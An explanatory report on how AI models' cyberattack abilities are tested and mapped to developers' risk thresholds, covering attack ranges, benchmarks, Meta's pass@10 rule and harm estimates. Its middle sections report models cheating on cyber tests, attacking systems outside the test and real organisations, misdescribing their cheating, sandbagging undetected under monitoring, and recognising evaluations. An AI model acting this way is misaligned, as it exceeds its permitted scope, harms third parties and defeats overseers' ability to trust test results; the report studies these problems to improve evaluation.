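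The failed runs of three rather different models stopped, on average, about halfway along the chain. One possible explanation is a bottleneck near the middle that is harder than most of the later steps, so a model that gets past it will often finish. The averages can't confirm this, because individual runs may have stopped at many different steps. But if this is right, Kimi K3 is closer to completing the attack regularly than its average suggests, since it may need to improve at only one or two steps.

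Which score matters more depends on the attacker. A beginner who leaves everything to the model gains nothing from a partial attack, so the number of complete runs is the better measure. A ransomware gang with one skilled member could have that person do the difficult step and leave the rest to the model. For them, a model that reliably completes 24 steps might be more useful than one that finishes the whole attack half the time, and anyone applying Meta's test of a "substantial" contribution would have to take this into account.

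Neither score directly measures the amount of work. AISI's step score gives every step the same weight, although one may take an expert a few minutes and another several hours. A model that completes half of the steps could therefore have done much less than half of the work.

### What a larger budget changes

AISI tested older models such as GPT-4o with a budget of 10 million tokens and newer ones with up to 100 million, and found that models continued to make progress across these budgets. The results beyond 10 million tokens are less certain, because AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. If those five runs happened to be good ones, the average would rise even if the extra tokens had no effect.

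McFadyen and colleagues checked whether each model was still improving when it reached the limit. They calculated

g = [y(100M) − y(50M)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the percentage of steps completed within a given number of tokens. The result, g, is the number of percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would add if progress continued at the same rate. Suppose a model has completed 60% of the steps at 50 million tokens and 63% at 100 million. Then g is about 10, and a budget of one billion tokens would add roughly three of the 32 steps.

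McFadyen and colleagues treated a value below 1 as a sign that the model had leveled off. Three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off at a low score, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos checkpoint had leveled off at a high score, though it didn't finish every run. After testing the first checkpoint, AISI had expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, so the newer one may have come closer to its limit within the same budget.

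A small budget therefore tends to make a model look less capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this error may grow as models advance. In their experiments, newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they could solve harder tasks. A developer that tested every model with the same small budget might miss much of the improvement from one generation to the next.

AISI uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens for some of its shorter tasks. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but it keeps results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a trend. These are good reasons to use a low limit for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

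When a test is used to set a threshold, its token budget should match the attacker's resources. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The ransomware group that Murray and colleagues describe has about $1 million, enough for more than 11,000 runs at $85 each. At that price, testing the scenario with 10 million tokens would cap the group's spending at about $8.50.

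### Scenarios based on real incidents

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, uses branching attack routes in its *CyScenarioBench* rather than a fixed chain of steps like AISI's. Its designers study real incidents and extract the decisions the attackers faced. They arrange these decisions in an *attack tree*, a diagram of possible routes that shows what an attacker needs before taking each one. They then build networks that resemble those of real organizations but that no model has seen.

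The model may have several routes to the objective, and some may lead nowhere. Some scenarios include simulated employees whose willingness to believe a deceptive message depends on their job. In others, the model has to find a password in a recording of a meeting. The networks, unlike The Last Ones, also contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker's actions.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on these scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of the ten at least once. Whole attacks need their own test because small failure rates compound over a long attack. Sol averaged 94% on short network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 27% on the full scenarios.

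Irregular acknowledges that its simulated companies can't reproduce all the complexity of real ones and that it can only roughly measure how errors build up over a long attack. CyScenarioBench also doesn't fully cover attacks in which several AI agents work together.

### Tests on real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that replaces the simulated company with real software and devices, such as current phones, routers and databases. Nobody plants a vulnerability or tells the model where to look. Each challenge sets a starting point and a goal, such as starting from an ordinary app on a phone and reading the phone's contacts. A successful attack has to produce evidence that a program can check. To detect partial progress as well, Irregular may install an app with an unusual name on a phone. If a model that is supposed to have access only to the browser mentions that name,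 it has probably bypassed the browser's restrictions.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty before any model attempts them.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 14% | 63% |
| **Medium** | 15% | 30% |
| **Hard** | 17% | 39% |
| **Elite** | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty categories don't predict a model's success very well. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Nobody can know how difficult it is to find a flaw that nobody has found yet. Irregular says it adjusts its estimates after seeing the results and readers should judge a model by the whole set. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is more informative than the rate in any one category.

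Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In one case, the model took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps a compromised browser from affecting the rest of the computer. However, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that expert-led testing at OpenAI produced a series of exploits that escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

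The two results are compatible if OpenAI's experts chose different targets or got better performance from the model. For a threshold, OpenAI's success should count for more than Irregular's failure, because one working attack is enough to show that an attack is possible, while a failed one may only show that the testers didn't find the right approach.

FrontierCyber tests a model's ability to find vulnerabilities more realistically than The Last Ones does, but it usually covers less of an attack, such as taking over a phone rather than moving through a company's network to its most valuable files. Irregular says future versions may require a model to move between several machines and services.

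Irregular has a commercial interest in these results. It worked with OpenAI on the Astra evaluation, depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and benefits if people regard its tests as the best way to measure them. It also keeps the CyScenarioBench scenarios private, so outsiders can't check the scores. In AISI's independent tests, Sol also failed and Astra also succeeded on Zero Energy. This gives some support to the claim that Astra is much stronger, but not to the exact figure of 59%.

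### Where test networks are easier than real ones

The most important gap is the lack of defenders, which makes results too high. On The Last Ones, nobody is there to notice a strange login and disconnect the machine. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

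No evaluator appears to have published a test in which the same model attacks the same network with and without human defenders, which would show how much defenders affect its success rate. CyScenarioBench comes closest because its monitoring tools respond to the attacker. Astra still succeeded in 59% of attempts, but Irregular has not reported its success rate with those tools switched off. Automated tools may also be easier to evade than an experienced security team.

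Testing without defenders may also exaggerate progress between models. In Irregular's short tasks on avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, although Astra was better at everything else. Irregular used only 22 short tasks in all, so the evidence is limited. Still, a model can apparently become much better at breaking into systems without becoming any better at staying hidden, and tests on an undefended range would show only the improvement in breaking in.

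A range may also impose no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. This too makes results too high, even if nobody is available to respond, because security software can block an account automatically. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of completing them all unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%, so a model that completes 60% of its runs on an undefended range would succeed only about 12% of the time with these alarms in place.

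Testers can't find the true figure just by counting the alarms a model would have set off on an undefended range, because the model faces no penalty there and might work more quietly if told to. FrontierCyber could eventually add this pressure by requiring a model to reach its goal without triggering certain alerts.

Planted weaknesses usually inflate results because they guarantee a path to the objective, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a network that has none. They can also let a model with limited skills complete the whole attack. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, but it never managed to run its own code on the target in ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Chrome. According to CAISI, the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Taking over a small, weakly defended network evidently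 doesn't require the skills needed to break into a modern browser.

Planted weaknesses can sometimes make a test network harder to attack than a real one. A range of 20 machines may have only one intended path, while a real company with 400 employees has many more accounts and forgotten servers. A model that fails at the intended step might have found another way through the real company. Zero Energy has no planted path, but its misconfigured router created one by accident, as an administrator's mistake might in a real network.

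Most ranges also give the model its initial access. If the scenario begins outside the company, the measured completion rate is too high because it doesn't account for the chance of failing to get in. In the instrument maker example, the chance of initial access is 30%, so a 60% completion rate inside the network becomes 18% overall. Anterola and colleagues note that a fixed starting point makes models easier to compare but leaves out the choice of how to get in, such as by phishing or exploiting a vulnerability.

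The starting point is accurate for other scenarios. Criminals who start with a bought password, as in one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, already have a way in, and so does a disloyal employee. In those cases, a developer has no reason to reduce the range result to account for initial access.

### When a score does not reflect skill

Test results are too high when a model remembers solutions from its training data, a problem called *contamination*. Testers can guard against it by keeping tasks private or using new ones. OpenAI built an internal test from recently disclosed vulnerabilities for this reason, according to Campus Technology. In that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities, so it could not have been recalling published solutions to those.

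Even a test on real systems becomes contaminated over time. Once a vendor discloses a flaw that a model found in FrontierCyber, a later model may know about it from its training data or look it up online. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only if they attempted the same version of the test at the same time.

Models with internet access can also search for solutions during a test. To make some cyber tests more realistic, UK AISI has given models access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have. In one case, however, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

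AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests. Models searched for solutions, attacked systems outside the test, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures are minimums because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

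Undetected cheating inflates a result. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and, to its knowledge, none of its reported results include successful cheating. Asking models about their behavior is not enough to detect cheating, because when AISI did so, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Cheating can also make a result too low. If testers count every run with cheating as a failure, they may underestimate what the model could have done by permitted means. Some forms of cheating also require real hacking skill. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. Testers should not count this as completing the assigned attack, but they should not treat it as evidence that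 the model is harmless either.

A model may also recognize that it is in a test, which could raise or lower its score. If it realizes that testers have planted a solution, it has good reason to keep looking, while a real attacker might give up or move on to another company, so the result would be too high.

Alternatively, a model might perform badly on purpose, which would make the result too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI had largely instructed the model to behave this way, so the finding doesn't show that Astra held back in any cyber test. But it weakens the argument that a model must be safe because it failed on a range. A completed attack shows that the model could carry it out under those conditions, but a failure may mean that it lacked the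 skill, ran out of tokens or did not try.

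## From test results to a decision that a threshold is crossed

If a model takes over a test network in one run out of ten, its developer still has to decide whether that result puts the model over the threshold. That decision requires a cutoff, preferably chosen before the results arrive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers have not yet settled how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. The 2026 version of Meta's framework gives a partial answer, with numbers.

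### Meta's cyber rule

Meta applies its rule separately to each way it plans to release a model. Testers begin with "simple" challenges, each with a single target, minimal defenses and a solution that takes only a few steps. The model gets no hints about the intermediate steps. Its score is pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. For the first two cyber outcomes, which concern network attacks and the exploitation of zero-days, the rule works as follows:

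1. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not have to test it further.
2. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not release it in the planned form until it has finished a set of harder tests.
3. If the model does well enough on the harder tests, the high rating stands.

Meta gives two examples of results that would be sufficient. In one, the model completes at least one realistic end-to-end attack on a corporate-scale network without triggering an alert. In the other, testers obtain working code that an AI agent uses to exploit a critical vulnerability in popular software.

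One sentence in the published rule has the condition backwards. Read literally, it says Meta moves on to the harder tests if a model falls *below* the 75% line, so stronger models would skip them. The next two steps in the document make clear that Meta meant the opposite, so this is almost certainly a drafting error. Meta should still correct it, because developers can face penalties in California for failing to follow their own frameworks.

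Meta bases the high level on "reliable and consistent success" at difficult, realistic challenges, but its network example requires success on only one challenge, scored by pass@10. The example gives no minimum score, so one success in ten attempts might be enough, which few people would call reliable. A model with this record could be rated high-risk under the example but moderate under the sentence that introduces it.

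Meta gives no numbers for other parts of the decision. It tests whether a model can automate a stage that currently limits attackers, but doesn't say what score would make the model high-risk. For fraud, the third outcome, experts look for the largest bottlenecks and Meta then sets a cutoff for each. Meta lists no cyber test result that would put a model at the critical level. It also doesn't explain why it chose 75%. It says it moves on to harder tests when a model performs at least as well as human experts, but it does not show that experts would score 75%.

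### What 75% in ten attempts means

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Setting this equal to 0.75 gives p = 1 − 0.25^(1/10), or about 0.13. A model can therefore reach Meta's threshold by succeeding in about one in eight attempts.

That low bar suits a first screening. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can fail nine times and try again, but an intruder on a live network may not get a second attempt.

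The 13% figure assumes that all the challenges are equally hard for the model. A model that always solves three quarters of them and never solves the rest also scores 75%, whether it gets one attempt or ten. A pass@10 of 75% can therefore correspond to an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 13% to 75%.

Real results can be closer to the second pattern. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, the model scored 65.4% on Cybench in single attempts and 79.0% within ten. It solved some challenges almost every time and others almost never. If it had had a 65.4% chance on every challenge, ten attempts would have been enough to solve practically all of them, but even 30 attempts raised its score only to 82.2%. Repetition therefore helps an attacker only with tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

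The score also depends on what counts as one attempt. Meta let Muse Spark submit up to 100 answers within each attempt, because human competitors in capture-the-flag contests can keep guessing too. Allowing only one answer would have lowered its single-attempt score on Cybench by 5.6 percentage points.

### Clearing a model and flagging one

Meta designs its simple tests to confirm that a risk is absent. Such tests are much better suited to this than to proving that a risk is present. A model that can't break into one poorly defended machine is unlikely to take over a whole network. If it does break in, it may still be unable to find its way through a network of twenty machines.

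Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a simple test flags all 10 along with 60 of the 90 harmless ones. All 30 models it clears are harmless, but only 10 of the 70 it flags (14%) are dangerous. If the test missed one dangerous model, 1 of the 31 cleared models (about 3%) would be dangerous. A developer could reasonably rely on the test to clear a model but would need better evidence before calling one dangerous.

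Meta's rule works only if the attack requires the skill that the test measures. A model could excel at mass-producing personalized phishing messages, one of Meta's enabling capabilities for network attacks, and still score 50% in every category of hacking challenge. The rule would clear that model for the network scenario, although a gang with its own hackers might need help with phishing. Meta tests social engineering separately, in its fraud assessment.

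A low score is also misleading if the model recognizes the test and holds back. Apollo Research tested Muse Spark independently and found that it showed awareness of being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had seen before. Meta followed up and found evidence of changed behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. However, Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, a possibility that behavioral tests alone can't rule out.

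The simple tests no longer filter out the most capable models, which will always move on to the harder tests. GPT-5.5, for example, solves every Cybench challenge in a single attempt, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). In Meta's reports, the harder tests include only ten complete network attacks.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a more gradual method. Testers run tasks at several levels of difficulty, many times each, and plot the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses a cutoff chosen beforehand, such as 10%. Assessing risk then requires working out which combinations of capabilities would be enough for an attack. For example, skill at phishing alone would not let an AI agent attack a corporate network autonomously, but the danger would be much greater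 if the agent also had a basic knowledge of exploitation and lateral movement.

The method requires success rates to fall as tasks get harder, and enough tasks at each level to measure the rate. The results for Muse Spark 1.1, an updated version of the model, met neither condition on 40 short tasks developed by Irregular. Meta reports average success rates of 74% on the easy tasks, 63% on the medium ones, 78% on the hard ones and 0% at the expert level. The rate drops below 10% only at the expert level, which has only one task. If the model had solved that task a few times, Irregular's method would have found no upper limit to its ability.

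### Meta's ratings of three Muse models

Meta has used its rule on its own models, with different results in April and July 2026.

| | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Meta AI assistant | Chat in the Meta AI assistant | Meta AI assistant, and an interface for outside developers that supports tools |
| **Cybench, pass@10** | 79.0% | Not retested | 97.0% |
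| **Full attack scenarios completed** | 0 of 10 | Not retested | 1 of 10 |
| **Cyber risk before safeguards** | Moderate | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| **Cyber risk after safeguards** | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark scored above the 75% cutoff on the simple tests, so it needed the harder ones. Irregular used its own harness to run the model 20 times on each of the ten scenarios in its CyScenarioBench, and the model failed all 200 runs. Meta reports that the model solved 19 of 27 isolated tasks but could not combine those skills, and that it consistently failed when it had to move from one machine to another. The 200 failures are fairly strong evidence that the model could not complete these scenarios on its own, so its score on the simple tests was not proof of danger.

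The evidence on vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Muse Spark completed 43.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real open-source software. Each task requires a model to produce an input that crashes the program, but an attacker would have to do more than that to take control of it. Meta judged that this result was not enough for a high rating.

Muse Spark Contemplating has several AI agents work on a problem together and uses much more computing power per answer. Meta kept its cyber rating at moderate or lower without running new tests of whole attacks, according to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta argued that people could use the model only through a chat window, without the tools an attack would require, and that Muse Spark had not reached the high level even with such tools. It also judged that using several agents would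 add little for a given token budget.

The argument about the chat window is convincing for this release. The argument about the budget is weaker, because Contemplating is designed to spend more on each problem, and larger budgets often help models get further through an attack. Meta's summary of the new results includes only one measure of cyber capability, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which the score rose from 89.8% to 91.1%.

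Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of Irregular's ten scenarios, in one of 20 attempts. Meta reports this as a pass@20 result, although its rule uses pass@10. A random ten of the 20 attempts would include the successful one half the time, so the best estimate of pass@10 for that scenario is 50%. In its account of the scenarios, Meta doesn't say whether the successful run triggered an alert, even though the example in its rule depends on this.

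The example about vulnerabilities supports a high rating more directly. In ExploitGym, a model must write a working exploit for a known vulnerability. Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 solved 5 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 7 with a four-hour limit. The targets include widely used programs, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and the Linux kernel. A single exploit of a critical flaw in software this popular would seem to match Meta's example, even though the model failed more than 99% of the tasks.

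Meta concluded that it could not rule out the high level and adopted that rating as a precaution. But elsewhere in the same report, Meta says the model "demonstrated" capabilities matching the high level. Readers can't tell whether Meta thought the model had met the criteria or only that it might have.

Either way, the high level covers a wide range of ability. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26%. Under Meta's example, both would probably be at the same level.

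Meta then released Muse Spark 1.1 because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. In one test of those safeguards, Meta combined 80 requests for prohibited hacking help with instructions designed to get around refusals. Meta reports that 2.8% of these attacks succeeded against the protected system, compared with more than 30% for each of three rival models.

This is a good result, but Meta measures the safeguards per attempt and the model's hacking ability over ten attempts. If every request had a 2.8% chance of getting through each time, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 25% chance (1 − 0.972¹⁰) of getting through at least once. The true figure could be lower, because some requests may never get through and Meta watches for persistent misuse, or higher, if attackers learn from their failures. Meta's cyber rule does not set an acceptable failure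 rate for safeguards, so this last step depends on the judgment of Meta's managers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided

OpenAI's cyber levels describe abilities but don't name a test score. The first model it launched at the High level was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this classification as a precaution. According to Anterola and colleagues, the model averaged only about 11 steps in ten runs of The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, and never completed it. A model can also reach the High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, so this result doesn't mean that OpenAI made a mistake. It does show that OpenAI didn't need to see a completed network attack before acting.

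OpenAI also classified GPT-5.5 as High in April. It introduced safeguards and a program that gives trusted users more access, and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues call this a functioning commitment, in which a result "clearly crosses" a condition set in advance. OpenAI's response was concrete, but the results cross the condition less clearly than they suggest. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, on a weakly defended network with nobody responding to the attack. OpenAI's condition refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so someone still had to decide that the results were close enough.

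The decision on GPT-6 Astra involved a larger step from evidence to conclusion. On 1 September, less than four weeks after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). One way to reach that level is to develop exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but the reported evidence included only one hardened browser, and Irregular's own tests had suggested that Astra was not at the Critical level. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't publish, but based on the public evidence, it chose the more cautious reading. That was sensible, since waiting for proof that Astra could exploit many such systems would have delayed the decision until the danger was obvious.

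Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, did not trigger any procedure under the company's safety policy. Anterola and colleagues judge that the model met OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability. They report that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges in the AI Security Institute's tests and found a previously unknown vulnerability on its own. A newer version completed The Last Ones, another test, six times in ten.

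Anthropic was evidently cautious even without a threshold. It did not offer Mythos Preview to everyone, and in July Meta still described the model as unreleased. But outsiders have no published condition against which to check that decision, and Anthropic's policy doesn't oblige it to decide the same way about the next model.

### A common minimum for every developer

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum so that two companies with similar models would have to respond in the same way. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the budget at 100 million tokens and settle the harness and the number of runs beforehand. Companies could still adopt stricter limits. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered safeguards in April, but GPT-5.3-Codex would not have in February.

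They chose zero because they would have had to justify a specific limit such as 5%. They also argue that the first complete attacks marked a real change in what AI could do, since no model released before 2026 had completed one. This argument has some merit, because a complete attack can succeed without a skilled human. However, average progress rose gradually, from 11 steps for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.5. Part of the apparent jump comes from counting only the runs that reach the last step.

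Anterola and colleagues keep the decision from depending on one lucky run by using a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which is the range of true success rates that fit a test result, calculated by an exact method. A model crosses the threshold if the lower end of this interval is above zero.

Unfortunately, this gives no protection against a lucky run. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the success rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did. If the model succeeds once in n runs, that rate is the solution of

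1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.

With ten runs, p is about 0.25%. More runs make p smaller but never zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero could not have succeeded. The condition is therefore the same as requiring one completed attack. Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, would have crossed the threshold.

One genuine success proves that a model's success rate isn't zero. But almost any capable model may have a rate slightly above zero, so whether it crosses the threshold depends heavily on how many times testers run it.

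| True completion rate | Chance of crossing with 10 runs | Chance of crossing with 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 10% | 45% |
| **5%** | 40% | 95% |
| **20%** | 89% | Almost 100% |

Errors in the other direction are more worrying. When a model fails all ten runs, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or about 31%, so the model could still complete almost a third of its attacks. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5% because each failed all ten runs, but ten runs are too few to establish that.

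Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5% would make it less likely that a model crosses the threshold by luck, but a model would then need three successes in ten runs to cross it. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below the threshold on the institute's first result of two successes and crossed it on the later result of three. A model with a true success rate of 20% would stay below the threshold in about two thirds of ten-run tests.

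Running the test more times is a better solution. With 59 runs, a model that completes 5% of its attacks has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute paid $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a leading model. Testers should also read the record of any successful run, because otherwise they would wrongly count a model that cheated or exploited a fault in the range as having crossed the threshold.

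The shared minimum also has higher levels, including one for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. For that level, Anterola and colleagues suggest using all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym because, they say, the best systems solve only about 20% of them. That figure was out of date when they published it in July. Eleven days earlier, Meta had reported that Muse Spark 1.1, which it did not consider a leader in this area, solved 59% of the full set. CyberGym will soon have the same problem as Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues rejected because models already solve about 93% of it.

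### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't reproduce Meta's capability scores for Muse Spark 1.1 by running Cybench, although the benchmark is public, because Meta tested a version without training to refuse harmful requests and the public gets one with safeguards. CyScenarioBench, which mattered most to the ratings, is private, so outsiders also have to trust the reported results. In April, some of those results came from Irregular, an outside tester that ran the scenarios itself, and Meta reported no significant difference when it repeated them with its own harness. In July, Meta did not attribute its results on these scenarios to an outside tester.

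An independent body could check the shared minimum more easily, because every developer would use the same range, budget and harness. But Anterola and colleagues note that nobody has yet independently replicated the institute's results on The Last Ones.

Checking the safeguards would be harder still, because an auditor would need to know how often people get past identity checks, evade monitoring, break into other users' accounts or talk the model out of refusing. Developers hold most of this information. Anterola and colleagues conclude that outsiders could already verify part of the minimum but that nobody could enforce it, since no existing body has the power to demand such an audit from every developer and penalize false claims about safeguards.

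## Estimating the harm a scenario would cause

A completed attack on a test network shows that a model can break in. The harm the model could do also depends on how many people would use it that way and how much each victim would lose. Several research groups have tried to estimate both, and their results help show how far an outcome threshold can rely on an estimate of harm.

### The formula

For a single scenario, the expected harm in a year is

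E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. The harm that a model adds is the difference between the world with it (subscript 1) and the world without it (subscript 0):

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million. Of the $250 million increase, $100 million comes from the extra attempts at the old success rate, $100 million from the higher success rate on the original attempts, and $50 million from the higher success rate on the extra attempts.

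| Source of the added harm | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **More attempts, at the old success rate** | 5,000 × 2% × $1 million | $100 million |
| **A higher success rate on the old attempts** | 10,000 × 1% × $1 million | $100 million |
| **Interaction: the higher rate applied to the extra attempts** | 5,000 × 1% × $1 million | $50 million |

The interaction matters when a developer chooses safeguards. A usage limit that stopped all the extra attempts would prevent $150 million in harm, because it would also remove the interaction. So would a safeguard that brought the success rate back to 2%. But the two together would prevent only $250 million, so a developer that added up their separate benefits would claim to have prevented more harm than the model caused.

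The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The expected harm is $450 million for both a year with 450 thefts of $1 million each and a 1% chance of a single $45 billion disaster. Most people would want to treat these differently. A threshold meant to prevent catastrophes therefore needs to limit the largest single losses as well as the average.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

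Murray and colleagues used a six-step method, which they describe in full in a companion paper, to estimate how AI changes the harm from their nine attack scenarios:

1. They choose the scenarios.
2. They build a model of each one from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The first two multiply to give N.
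3. They estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. They choose benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Experts estimate how a model at each level of capability would change each factor.
6. A computer simulation combines these estimates into a range for the total harm.

The baseline figures come from government agencies, security companies, news reports and past cases, and most date from before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed the baseline for each scenario.

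Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected five. They ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such measure, so language models ranked its tasks, and a security expert checked part of the ranking.

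A model's level is the hardest task it can solve. For each of the five tasks, an expert imagines a model that can solve that task and all the easier ones, then estimates, for example, the chance that a ransomware gang using that model would gain initial access. These estimates convert a benchmark score into a value in the harm formula.

This step depends almost entirely on judgment. Nobody has measured how many more criminals would take up ransomware once a model could solve a particular cryptography puzzle. The link between benchmark performance and harm is weakest for social engineering, which neither benchmark tests. Murray and colleagues still had to use these benchmarks for the scenarios that rely on phishing, and they acknowledge this limitation.

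The benchmarks also have a ceiling. To represent the best AI of late 2025, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI agent's score of 12.5% on BountyBench. The highest level on their scale is a model that solves every task. Leading models have since come close to that level on Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues regard as saturated. A far more dangerous successor would therefore get almost the same values as these models for every factor that depends on Cybench.

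### What human and simulated experts estimated

For each factor and capability level in the ransomware case, the nine human experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the five simulated experts who assessed the other eight scenarios. It also estimated the ransomware case so that the researchers could compare its estimates with the human ones. One human expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

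The researchers combined the experts' answers using a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the total harm. The spread of the totals across many runs shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with 2025 AI, and significantly higher still with a model that could solve both benchmarks completely. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed across the scenarios, but none was the main cause in all of them. If this is right, tests that measure only the chance of success leave out a large part of the harm.

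The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated far more added harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups largely agreed about the chances of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 60% lower than the other's, its total is 0.4³, or about 6%, of the other's.

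Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may have systematically underestimated the harm, which would affect the eight scenarios that no human panel assessed. But the average of the human estimates lay above the middle half of the simulated totals, which means that a few very high values had pulled it up. If nine experts estimated the added harm at $1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 60 million, the average would be $9 million, although eight of them gave a figure of $5 million or less. A single expert's estimate would then put a developer over a limit of $6 million.

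An expert whose estimates are far from the others' may be right, and averaging is a reasonable way to take a serious warning into account. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts with unusual views were also less sure of them by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's estimates and the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were far from the group and still quite confident. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, as if AI would hinder the attackers, and another gave the same answer for all five capability levels.

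Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. This advice is sound, because the two groups' estimates differed tenfold on the only scenario that both assessed.

### A worldwide estimate in dollars

Anterola and colleagues instead begin with the harm from all cybercrime worldwide, divide it among types of attack, and estimate how much a model would add to the harm from each.

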